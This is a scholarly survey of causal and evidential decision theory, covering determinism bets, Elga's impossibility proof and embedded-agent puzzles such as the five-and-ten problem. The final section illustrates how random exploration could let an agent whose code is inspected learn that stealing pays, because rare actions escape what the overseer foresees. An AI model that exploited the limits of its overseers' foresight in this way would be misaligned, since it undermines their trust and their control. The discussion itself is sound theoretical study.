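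The comparison with Newcomb's problem also gives causalists a reason to accept the verdict. Adam Elga, whom McNamara quotes, says that those sympathetic to CDT are under some pressure to take Bet 1. Schwarz has a similar intuition about a case in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, where you would like P to be true and would also enjoy raising your hand, but P and the laws entail that you lower it. He regards P as in effect a prediction whose truth would be welcome news but is outside your control, so you may as well raise your hand.

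Schwarz also suspects that Ahmed's wording makes Bet 2 look better than it should. Ahmed first describes P as the claim that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. She can make that claim false by taking Bet 1, so it is within her control. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching what she does, her payoff depends on her act and not on the past. In both versions, CDT agrees that she should take Bet 2.

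In reply to the comparison, Ahmed says that many people would take both boxes even from an infallible predictor, whereas nobody he asked would take Bet 1. He also says that only a "space cadet" would believe in such a predictor, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism. He argues that denying determinism doesn't help CDT either. Suppose the laws make it 80% likely that some fact about the past matches the agent's choice between two bets. The first pays $3 if the fact holds and loses $1 otherwise, and the second pays $1 if it holds and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends the first bet because its payoff is better whether or not the fact holds. But if she takes that bet, the fact is only 20% likely to hold, so she should expect to lose 20 cents.

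But this version is Newcomb's problem with a less reliable predictor, and a two-boxer has already decided what to do in such cases. The bet on the laws is the more serious objection to CDT, because the arguments for two-boxing don't make it sensible to deny a theory for which you have excellent evidence.

### Changing the past instead

With Dorr's counterfactuals, CDT values both bets as Ahmed wants. If the agent took Bet 1, the past would have made P false, and if she took Bet 2, it would have made P true. Bet 1 is therefore worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $2. She can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction and the money are large-scale facts that a microscopic change to the past would not have altered.

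According to Schwarz, Ahmed objects that this theory no longer deserves to be called causal. The theory recommends Bet 2 because P would be true if the agent took the bet, although taking it does not cause P to be true. A causalist might reply that taking the bet does cause P to be true, following Price's view that causation depends on an agent's point of view. Ahmed responds that, if determinism is true, everything we do would then influence the distant past.

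Schwarz doesn't insist on the name, and he would prefer Dorr's version of CDT to EDT. But he thinks the objection is partly right. In his version of the bet, lowering your hand is mildly unpleasant and brings about nothing good, so it is hard to see what could make it the better choice.

Dorr's view also creates a problem about the past like the one Lewis's view creates about the laws. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a researcher with excellent evidence that the universe was once in some exact state. On Dorr's view, CDT permits her to deny that it was. In Gallow's version, which uses bets, you are certain that determinism is true and that the universe began in state c. Bet A pays $10 if the universe began in c and nothing otherwise, while Bet B pays $1 if it began in c and $11 otherwise.

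If you are going to take Bet A, you will get $10, but if you had taken Bet B, the universe would have begun in a different state and you would have got $11. If you are going to take Bet B, you will get $1, and you would have got nothing from Bet A. Bet B is better by $1 in both cases, so CDT tells you to bet against something you are certain of. According to Gallow, Dorr suggests that the situations where someone could face this choice are too strange for us to trust our judgements about them. Williamson and Sandgren answer that Newcomb's problem is also far-fetched, and that causalists want a theory that can deal with it.

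### Impossible worlds and the actual laws

Williamson and Sandgren want to hold both the past and the laws fixed. One of their proposals, which builds on work by Daniel Nolan, is to consider impossible worlds. On this proposal, if the past and L entail that the scientist endorses L, then the nearest world where she denies L is an impossible one in which the past is the same and L is still true.

Apart from this one impossibility, the world should be as much like a possible world as it can be. Nolan points out that a world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle seems fairly close to ours, while a world where every proposition is true does not. Without a restriction like this, the nearest world where the scientist denies L might be one where she also endorses L, and so is right.

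With the restriction, the scientist would be right to endorse L if and only if L is true, so endorsing it is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. The proposal also gives the right answer about the exact state of the early universe. However, Schwarz, who had considered a similar idea, worried about how to value contradictory outcomes. On the proposal, if the scientist denied L, L would still be true, the past would be the same, and she would have denied L, but these three claims cannot all be true together. Williamson and Sandgren accept this. They value the outcome by whether she is right in that world, and they deny that we may combine the claims to draw further conclusions.

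Williamson and Sandgren's other proposal uses only possible worlds, but changes what the scientist is betting on. They suggest that when she endorses L, she is making a claim about the actual world. Suppose L is actually true. In the nearest world where she denies L, a small miracle has occurred, so L is false there. But she has bet that L is false in the actual world, so she loses. Someone might insist that the bet concerns whichever world she would be in. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this is not a coherent decision, because her choice would affect which dependency hypothesis is true.

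Neither proposal helps with Ahmed's bet on the past. Under both, P can stay the same whichever bet the agent takes, so Bet 1 still does better in each column. Williamson and Sandgren admit that this is the wrong answer. They also describe a variant of the bet on the laws that has the same problem. A physicist tells the scientist that if L is true, it determines that she will not endorse it. Her credence in L is still 0.99, so under CDT she should still endorse it, although she can now be sure that she will be wrong if she does.

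The second proposal creates a further problem. Suppose a bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't. If your credence that you will take it is 0.2, the value of taking it under CDT is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 100 = $78. To deal with these cases, Williamson and Sandgren add a separate rule that an agent should disregard outcomes she knows would violate the laws.

### Letting the context decide

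McNamara keeps Stalnaker's formula but lets the context determine what to hold fixed, as it seems to in the conversation with the man on the roof. He thinks that each decision makes some question about the causal background salient, and that this question must have the same answer in the nearest worlds as in the actual world. The possible answers must be outside the agent's influence and compatible with each of her options, and each answer together with an option must settle the outcome.

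For the scientist, the salient question is whether L is true. If she holds the answer fixed, she should endorse L. In Newcomb's problem, the salient question is how much money is in the opaque box, and an agent who holds the answer fixed should take both boxes.

In the bet on the past, Bet 1 is better whether or not P is true. But the agent is almost certain of a deterministic theory, L, and if L is true, she would lose $1 by taking Bet 1 and gain $2 by taking Bet 2. She can't hold fixed both whether P is true and whether L is true, because P and L together rule out Bet 1. McNamara proposes holding neither fixed and allowing every way of ranking the worlds by similarity. He shows that the agent's credence that she would win if she took a bet then equals her credence that she wins given that she takes it. CDT therefore gives the same advice as EDT, which is to take Bet 2.

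This gives Ahmed's preferred answer to both bets and still recommends taking both boxes. But McNamara may not be able to keep treating Newcomb's problem differently from the bet on the past. Suppose the predictor worked out the agent's choice from the state of the world and L. If L is true, the prediction is right, so she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. The question of whether L is true then meets McNamara's conditions and competes with the question about the money, just as it competes with the question about P. If he treated the two cases alike, he would have to recommend taking one box. He refuses to hold fixed whether the predictor is right because that isn't independent of the agent's choice. He can't say the same of L, which is independent of her choice, so he would need another reason to say that the question about L isn't salient.

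### Holding the past and the laws fixed separately

Gallow rejects the principle in step 3 of Dorr's argument. In his semantics, a causal counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it. One correct model has variables for the agent's choice and for whether a miracle happens. Neither influences the other, so if we change the choice, there is still no miracle. Another has variables for her choice and the initial conditions of the universe, and if we change the choice, the initial conditions stay the same.

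No correct model contains the initial conditions, the occurrence of a miracle and the agent's choice as three separate variables. A correct model must let us set each variable independently of the others, but the initial conditions and the absence of miracles together leave only one possible choice. So although the initial conditions would have been the same if she had chosen differently, and there would still have been no miracle, we can't infer that both would have been true together. The restriction also helps with other cases. Suppose a die has landed on 5. If we put "it lands high" and "it lands odd" in one model as separate variables, we will have to say either that it would still have been odd if it had not been high, or that it would still have been high if it had not been odd, and neither seems true.

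Gallow's theory therefore lets the scientist endorse L, and in his own bet about the initial conditions it recommends Bet A, which would pay $10, while Bet B would pay $1. Ahmed's bet on the past is harder, because P varies with the agent's choice in every world that obeys the actual laws. To decide whether her choice influences P, Gallow looks at nearby worlds where she chooses each bet, and he leaves open whether those worlds contain small miracles or slightly different pasts. If they contain miracles, P does not vary with her choice, and Bet 1 is better. If they have different pasts, P is true whenever she takes Bet 2 and false whenever she takes Bet 1. By Gallow's definition, her choice would then influence something that happened ten million years ago, and Bet 2 would be better.

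His theory gives no answer when a bet depends on the past and the laws together, such as one that pays only if the universe began in c *and* there are no miracles. Gallow thinks it is unclear what you should do in such a case. You can't control either fact, but you may be able to control the combination, as with the coin in your pocket.

In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz objects that a combined bet may be just the sum of two simple bets. Suppose one deal wins you $1 if there are no miracles and loses you $1 if there are, and another wins you $1 if the universe began in c and loses you $1 if it didn't. Gallow's theory recommends accepting each deal, but it gives no recommendation about a single deal that pays their total of $2, $0 or −$2.

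Combined bets are also a problem for EDT. Schwarz imagines that you have strong evidence for both L and a description of the early universe, which together entail that you will endorse their conjunction. If you suppose that you deny the conjunction, it must be false, so you are certain to be right. If you suppose that you endorse it, you still have a small chance of being wrong. You should therefore deny it, whether you treat the supposed choice as news or as a change.

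Savage's framework can avoid this conclusion because it can assign the outcome "wrong" to denying the conjunction in a state where the conjunction is true, even though no possible world contains both that state and that act. But we would need to explain why this outcome is the right one, and the explanations that Schwarz considers bring back his worry about contradictory outcomes.

He has since come to favour the view that there is no fact about what the agent should do in either of Ahmed's bets, because supposing a different choice is undefined in those cases. That view may be tolerable for a bet on the exact state of the world ten million years ago, but it is much harder to accept when a scientist only has to decide whether to endorse the theory that her evidence supports.

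## Elga's impossibility proof and the replies to it

Lewis's counterfactuals hold the past fixed and lead a scientist to deny laws she believes in, while Dorr's hold the laws fixed and let the distant past vary with her choice. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no rule for supposing that one acts differently, whether one of these or a new one, gives both of the verdicts that causalists are under pressure to accept. The proof covers every theory that ranks options using such a rule, called a supposition function, including EDT.

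### Two cases and three claims

Elga simplifies Ahmed's bets on the laws and on the past so that both involve the same two propositions:

- **D**: certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature and have no exceptions.
- **H**: at the first moment of 1900, the world was in a state that, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand now.

H concerns only the state of the world in 1900, so it can be true even if D is false. You can raise your hand or keep it down, and you are certain that your choice influences neither D nor H. You think D is more likely to be true than false.

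In "Betting on the laws", you endorse D by raising your hand and deny D by keeping it down. You get the scientist's payoffs, 1 if you are right and 0 if you are wrong.

In "Newcomb on the past", you have the same options and the same credences but different desires. You very much want H to be true, which is worth M to you, and you would slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T:

| | H is true | H is false |
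|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million in the opaque box. Keeping your hand down corresponds to taking both boxes.

Elga gives names to three claims:

- **Bet**: in "Betting on the laws", you should endorse D.
- **Two-box**: in "Newcomb on the past", you should keep your hand down.
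- **Suppositional**: some theory that ranks options by a supposition function gives the right verdict in every case of both kinds.

### The proof

Two combinations of H, D and an act are impossible. If D is true and you raise your hand, then the state of the world in 1900 and D together led to your raising it, so H is true. You therefore can't raise your hand in a world where D is true and H is false. And if D and H are both true, they entail that you raise your hand, so you can't keep it down. The table shows your credences on the supposition of each act, with zeros for the impossible combinations:

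| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The proof then runs as follows:

1. In "Betting on the laws", endorsing D is worth your credence in D supposing that you raise your hand, which is a. Denying D is worth your credence that D is false supposing that you keep your hand down, which is d + f. By Bet, a > d + f.
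2. In "Newcomb on the past", raising your hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth Md + T, because you get T whether or not H is true.
3. By Two-box, M(a + b) < Md + T, so a + b − d < T/M.
4. This must hold however small T is compared with M, because the dominance argument is as good for a penny as for a thousand dollars. So a + b − d can't be greater than 0, which means that d − b ≥ a.
5. From steps 1 and 4, d − b > d + f, so f + b is less than 0. But f and b are probabilities, so neither can be negative.

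The fourth step is needed because a theory could give both verdicts in a single case. If T were always a thousandth of M, the two verdicts would require only that b + f be less than 0.001.

To see how particular theories fail, suppose your credence in D is 0.9, and that you think H is as likely as not, whether or not D is true. The values are then:

| | Endorse D | Deny D | Raise your hand for H | Keep it down |
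|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past held fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50M | 0.50M + T |
| Laws held fixed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95M | 0.05M + T |

When you suppose that you raise your hand, you have to move the 0.45 of your credence that is in worlds where D is true and H is false. If you hold the past fixed, it goes to worlds where you raise your hand and D is false, so endorsing D looks bad. If you hold the laws fixed, it goes to worlds where D and H are both true, so raising your hand looks like a way of getting H.

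Elga proves a second result that relies on neither verdict. Causalists tell an agent to hold fixed whatever she can't influence, so supposing either act should leave her credences in D and H unchanged. But this is impossible if her credence in D is above one half. On the supposition that she raises her hand, H is true in every world where D is true, so H must be at least as likely as D. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H is false in every world where D is true, so "not H" must be at least as likely as D. If neither supposition changes her credences in D and H, then H and "not H" are both at least as likely as D. Her credences in H and "not H" add up to 1, so her credence in D can't be more than one half.

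### Denying that there is a choice

A causalist could give up Bet by claiming that you do influence the laws. Elga mentions that Adam Bales has some sympathy for this idea if laws are only summaries of what happens, since your act is one of the things they summarise. But it is odd to think that a scientist could make a well-supported theory of physics false by writing that it is false.

Joyce responded that these are not genuine Newcomb problems. In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, he pointed out that if D is true, only one of your acts is possible, so whatever you do, you could not have done better. Elga treats this response as a reason to reject Two-box, because it denies that a dominance argument applies. As Kment describes Joyce's view, however, if you are unsure of D, you should compare your options on the assumption that D is false, because only then do you have a choice. In "Newcomb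 on the past", this favours keeping your hand down, as a two-boxer would want. Applied to "Betting on the laws", it favours denying D, so it requires giving up Bet rather than Two-box.

Kment shows that ignoring the possibility of determinism could be expensive. Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. If you ignore the possibility that determinism is true, you should bet on indeterminism, because that bet pays $1 more if determinism is false.

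Joyce allows that someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella makes a genuine decision even if the laws determine it, because she only needs to distinguish rain from no rain. On his view, her choice is no longer a genuine decision when her payoff depends on the facts that determine it. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) object that compatibilists, who think that people can make real choices in a deterministic world, have no reason to make this exception. The agent knows no more about what she will do when her payoff depends on those facts than when it doesn't, and it is unclear why caring about them should turn her decision into a mere prediction.

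They also describe a case where the facts rule out one option but leave a choice between two others:

| | P, which rules out A | Q, which rules out B | R, which rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

You have a real choice in every column, so Joyce can't dismiss the case. But if you think P is likely, CDT recommends A, even though you know its only good outcome can't happen. To avoid this advice, you need to ignore particular cells of the table rather than whole columns.

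### Selective causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson build a theory around that idea. Selective causal decision theory has three steps:

1. Identify combinations of an act and a dependency hypothesis that are not worth taking seriously. A combination belongs on this list if you are certain that it would violate the actual laws.
2. For each act, set aside the hypotheses that you have ruled out in combination with it, and scale up your credences in the rest until they add up to 1.
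3. Calculate the act's expected utility as in CDT, using these adjusted credences. Choose an act with the highest result, provided that at least one of its combinations was worth taking seriously.

Their example is Simone, who is certain that the universe is deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on a proposition about the past, and her credence in the proposition is 0.99. If she bets and the proposition is true, she wins a car worth $10,000. If she bets and it is false, she loses $10. She also knows that if the proposition is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet.

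If the past is held fixed, CDT values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or about $9,900. But Simone can't win the car without a violation of the laws. Selective CDT removes that outcome, so losing $10 gets a credence of 1. The bet is then worth −$10 and refusing it is worth $0, so she should refuse.

A defender of CDT might reply that Simone should keep deliberating, as Joyce recommended in unstable cases. As she leans towards betting, she becomes less confident in the proposition about the past, and when her credence in it falls to about 0.001, the options tie. Sandgren and Williamson answer that indifference is already a mistake, since betting can only lose her money.

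They insist that the theory is still causal. EDT would ignore the car because Simone has no chance of winning it given that she bets. Selective CDT ignores it because she knows she can't lawfully bring it about, and then evaluates the remaining outcomes causally. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, no combination would violate a law, so the theory recommends the same choices as CDT.

In "Newcomb on the past", if you are certain of D, you can't lawfully raise your hand when H is false or keep it down when H is true. Raising it is then worth M and keeping it down is worth T, so Williamson and Sandgren's theory rejects Two-box whenever M is greater than T. The theory doesn't resolve "Betting on the laws" on its own, so they repair that case separately, with impossible worlds or by tying the bet to the actual laws. Their full account therefore needs two unrelated changes to CDT.

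Another difficulty is how certain an agent must be before she can ignore an outcome. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring complete certainty, high confidence or knowledge, but don't choose between them. If the theory requires complete certainty, the slightest doubt about whether the laws rule out Simone's winning will raise the value of the bet from −$10 to about $9,900. Lowering the threshold to 0.99 would only move the jump to that level of confidence. Requiring knowledge may fit ordinary judgements better, but the theory could then give different advice to two agents with the same credences.

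Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that the theory handles Ahmed's cases and lets people deliberate about predetermined choices. But he doubts that it can recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, which was the original reason for having CDT. The theory's definition supports his doubt in at least one version. If the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction, the theory rules out both mistaken predictions, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

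Even when the predictor is fallible, the advice can depend on how detailed the dependency hypotheses are. Suppose the agent is certain of determinism, thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, and expects the prediction to be right 99% of the time. If her hypotheses specify only what is in the opaque box, she rules nothing out and takes both boxes. If they also specify which choice the past and the laws determine, she evaluates each choice using only the hypotheses on which she is determined to make it. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, as in EDT.

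Sandgren and Williamson can answer that the extra detail doesn't belong in a dependency hypothesis, which should contain only what is needed to specify how outcomes depend on acts. But an example of Kment's suggests that the theory sometimes needs that detail. Suppose you are certain of determinism, and yesterday someone tossed a coin that you think landed heads with probability 0.4. Let P be the proposition that the past and the laws determine that you keep your arm down. You win $1 by raising your arm if P is true or the coin landed heads, and by keeping it down if P is true and the coin landed tails. If you raise your arm, P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, P is true, so you win only if the coin landed tails. Kment concludes that you should keep your arm down, because that gives you a 0.6 chance of winning instead of 0.4.

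On Kment's reading, Selective CDT can't give this advice, because winning and losing are both compatible with the laws whichever act you choose, so the theory excludes no outcome. If your credence in P is 0.5, raising your arm is worth $0.70 and keeping it down is worth $0.30. (Ruling out combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses, as Sandgren and Williamson do, changes these values to about $0.57 and $0.43, but raising your arm is still worth more.) The theory's advice would match Kment's if its hypotheses always specified whether P is true. But adding that sort of detail makes it recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

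### Weighing the chance that the choice is predetermined

Kment accepts this consequence. He thinks an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't influence, including the laws. This amounts to a weighted average of the two traditional theories:

U(A) = w × (EDT's value for A if those facts determine the choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A if they don't)

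The weight w is her credence that those facts determine whether she does A, given that they are compatible with her doing it.

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the agent thinks she is equally likely to make either choice. If she is certain that nothing outside her influence determines her choice, w is 0 and she should take both boxes, because her expected payoff is $501,000 for both boxes and $500,000 for one. If she is certain that something outside her influence does determine it, w is 1 and she should take one box, because her expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. If w is the same for both options, they tie when w is 1/980. Now suppose she thinks a predetermined choice is equally likely to be either one, and the other figures stay the same. She should then take one box if her credence that her choice is predetermined exceeds about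 0.002.

Almost anyone who takes determinism seriously would then have to become a one-boxer in the standard problem, which causalists may find harder to accept than the loss of Two-box in one strange case. Kment notes that the verdict depends on the agent's credences, but with the usual prizes, a very small credence in predetermination is enough to change it.

Kment also discusses the objection that an option's value can change discontinuously. Suppose the agent is certain that the facts outside her influence give one of her options a chance of 0.9999 but don't determine which she will choose. Taking one box is still worth $500,000. If she becomes certain that those facts determine her choice, the value of taking one box jumps to $990,000. Kment replies that we should expect this jump. With a chance of 0.9999, both options remain possible, so assuming that one of them is possible gives her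 no evidence about what is in the boxes. Under determinism, assuming that she can take one box amounts to assuming that she does take it, which is excellent evidence that the million is there.

The theory usually tells an agent to endorse a deterministic theory she believes, but not always. Kment describes a case in which you are certain that exactly one of these things is true:

- D is true, and the past and D determine that you deny it (credence 0.6).
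- D is true, and the past and D determine that you endorse it (credence 0.1).
- D is false, and the laws leave your choice to chance (credence 0.3).

Your credence in D is 0.7. But endorsing D is incompatible with the first possibility, so you evaluate endorsing it using only the other two. That gives a credence of 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 that you would be right. Denying D is incompatible with the second possibility, so you evaluate denying it using only the first and third, which gives a credence of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 that you would be right. You should therefore deny D. Elga's Bet is supposed to hold whenever your credence in D is above one half, so Kment has to give up that claim too.

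He defends this verdict by attacking the principle that you should bet on the more likely of two propositions you can't influence when the prizes are the same. Suppose you are offered a bet that pays if the past and the laws determine that you don't take it. Even if you think they probably do, you know that you would lose by taking the bet, so the example is convincing. But in the case of D, you would be denying a theory you are 70% sure of, which looks too much like the advice that made Lewis's version of CDT unattractive.

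### Changing the credences or the rule

The other response is to keep both verdicts and give up Suppositional. Elga mentions theories that use impossible worlds and Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both verdicts but has its own apparent counterexamples. Fusco's (2023) reply in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* makes fewer changes. She accepts that the proof is valid, but denies that an agent has the same credences in both problems by the time the agent acts.

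In the proof, the agent has different desires in the two problems but the same credences. Elga notes that the agent must therefore be ignorant of her desires, or wrong about them, in at least one problem, and suggests that her credences might not cover her own values. Fusco thinks the difference in desires matters more than Elga suggests. She compares the laws to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and treats H as the information that D predicts the agent will raise her hand. As the agent leans towards raising it, she becomes more confident of H. The prizes affect which way she leans, so through decision dependence they also affect her credence in H.

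Her illustration concerns someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. In one problem, a predictor who is never wrong has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the person to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected her to go. In a separate problem, another such predictor has put $20 in her bank account if she expected her to stay, and there is $5 waiting in Secaucus in any case. The causal values depend on her credence that she will stay:

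| Credence that she will stay | Hidden cash: stay | Hidden cash: go | Bank account: stay | Bank account: go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.75 | $15 | $20 |
| almost 1 | $10 | $0 | $20 | $25 |
| almost 0 | $0 | $15 | $0 | $5 |

If she starts at 0.75 and deliberates as Skyrms recommends, she becomes certain that she will stay in the hidden-cash problem and certain that she will go in the bank-account problem. Her credences are the same in both problems at the start but differ by the time she acts. Fusco argues that Elga has shown only that no single set of credences can support both of his verdicts at the moment of choice, which doesn't rule out reaching both verdicts from the same starting credences.

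Fusco would go further than Skyrms and let an agent become more confident that she will choose an option that currently looks worse, provided that it looks best once she is certain she will choose it. The person in Hoboken could then take the bus to Secaucus for the $15, even though going looks worse at first.

But the example doesn't reproduce Elga's difficulty. With a credence of 0.75, staying is better in the hidden-cash problem and going is better in the bank-account problem, so one set of credences supports both choices without any deliberation. Elga proves that this can't happen in his cases.

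Deliberation also doesn't help with the two rules of supposition compared above, because becoming more confident of one act won't reverse the ranking under either rule as long as your credence in D stays the same. If you hold the past fixed, denying D is better whatever your act credences, as it was for the scientist. If you hold the laws fixed, raising your hand in "Newcomb on the past" is better by M times your credence in D, minus T, which doesn't depend on your act credences either.

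Fusco assumes that supposing an act doesn't change your credence in anything you are sure the act doesn't influence. By Elga's second result, this can't be true of both D and H while your credence in D is above one half, whether at the beginning or the end of deliberation. Fusco says she isn't committed to a view on whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had acted differently. She can stay neutral in the New Jersey case, where the prizes depend only on the predictions. It is harder to see how she can when one of the prizes depends on whether D is true.

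She could hold the laws fixed in "Betting on the laws" and the past fixed in "Newcomb on the past". Elga regards a theory of this kind as worth exploring, but it needs a general way to decide which rule applies, especially in problems that combine the two cases. Fusco discusses such a combination, in which raising your hand both endorses D and gives up T. Let M be $1,000,000, let T be $1,000, and let the prize for being right about D be $2,000. Fusco thinks that if the prize for being right about D is large enough compared with T, you have a very strong reason to raise your hand. With the credences used earlier, the values are:

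| | Raise your hand | Keep it down |
|---|---|---|
| Past held fixed | $500,900 | $502,100 |
| Laws held fixed | $951,800 | $51,200 |

If you hold the past fixed, keeping your hand down is still the better option, however large the prize for being right about D. If you hold the laws fixed, you should raise your hand, but mostly because doing so seems to secure the million, and two-boxers reject that reasoning.

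## Agents that can work out their own choice in advance

In Ahmed's and Elga's cases, an agent may believe that the past and the laws determine her choice, but she cannot calculate what it will be. A computer program that knows its own code and situation might be able to. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes the resulting puzzle. Suppose the program's decision procedure f, applied to the problem x, outputs option b, so that f(x) = b. To find out that b is best, the program has to compare it with another option, c, by considering what would happen if f(x) = c. But f(x) = c is mathematically false, like 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Lewis made room for a different choice by changing the laws, and Dorr by changing the past, but neither change affects what a given procedure outputs when it runs correctly on a given problem.

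### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. In the version of this problem that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, present, the agent and its world are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code:

- **World:** if the agent outputs 10, pay $10. If it outputs 5, pay $5.
- **Agent:** spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the world pays x, and if the agent outputs 10, the world pays y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. On finding a proof in which x is greater than y, output 5. Otherwise, output 10.

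If the agent searches long enough, it takes the $5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

In the formal systems that mathematicians use for proofs, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. For example, if you don't jump off the roof, the sentence "if you jump off the roof, you will fly" is true in this sense.

The other fact is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P. This is surprising because we might expect a trustworthy system to accept "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" for every sentence P, including sentences it can't prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes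 that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, the world pays $5, and if the agent outputs 10, the world pays $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5.
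3. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so the system can prove the sentence in step 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

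The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let G be "if there is a proof of G, then P is true". Suppose there is a proof of G. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that the proof exists, and together these give a proof of P. We are assuming that if there is a proof of P, then P is true, so P is true. We have now shown that if there is a proof of G, then P is true, which is exactly what G says. This is a proof of G, so P follows.

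Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof spurious, although the proof contains no mistake and P is true. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can have the same trouble when it reasons about the case in which it does.

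Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example by making $10 the default. Suppose instead that the agent looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one that gives a payoff for each option. It takes the $10, because there is a very short proof that each bill pays its face value. But replacing the world's program with a convoluted one that does the same thing would make this straightforward proof much longer. The spurious proof would stay short, because it doesn't depend on the details of how the world would respond.

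### Why conditioning doesn't help

An evidentialist would use conditional credence instead of the logician's "if". But an agent that is certain it will take the $5 has credence 0 that it will take the $10, so its credence that it gets $10 given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. This agent can calculate its credences about its own acts, whether or not ordinary deliberators have such credences. Standard probability theory even requires it to, because the theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and the output of a known program is a logical truth. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that if EDT simply skips options with a credence of zero, an agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain how many boxes she will take will take that many, whatever else she believes.

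Real computers sometimes malfunction, so perhaps the agent should never be certain of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that this uncertainty can make the conditional credences defined but useless. They describe an agent that almost always takes an inferior option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. To add numbers to their example, suppose that going left is worth 5, going right is worth 10, and damaged circuits subtract 100. There is a 0.001 chance that a ray damages the circuits and sends the agent right, and the agent never goes right otherwise.

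| | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 5 | −90 |
| Holding the chance of damage fixed | 4.9 | 9.9 |

The first row implies that the agent should go left. The agent is right that it would go right only if a ray had damaged it, but this is true only because it reasons this way.

The second row is CDT's calculation, and it gives the right advice. But in nearly all the worlds CDT uses to evaluate going right, no ray strikes and the program runs exactly as written, yet it produces an output that the program as written doesn't produce. A causal modeller can avoid this contradiction by treating the agent's action as a single variable and setting it from outside. In the five-and-ten problem, that is enough to make the agent take the $10. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate model of a computer contains transistors and no variable called "the agent's action",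 so someone has to decide where in the model to intervene. If some choices take more computation and might overheat the machine, a model that leaves out the transistors could miss an important consequence. Setting the action from outside also leaves open what happens to a second machine that runs the same program.

Another idea is to let the agent be uncertain about mathematics. A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version of the five-and-ten problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent still isn't guaranteed to learn to take the $10, because it can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take.

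### Experimenting and playing chicken

One remedy is random exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an option at random. If it faces similar problems often enough, it learns how well each option turns out. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an action may have different consequences when it is unexpected than when the agent takes it regularly. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. If she would steal only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it or may not hold it against her, so she could learn that stealing is profitable, even though nobody would hire her if she stole regularly.

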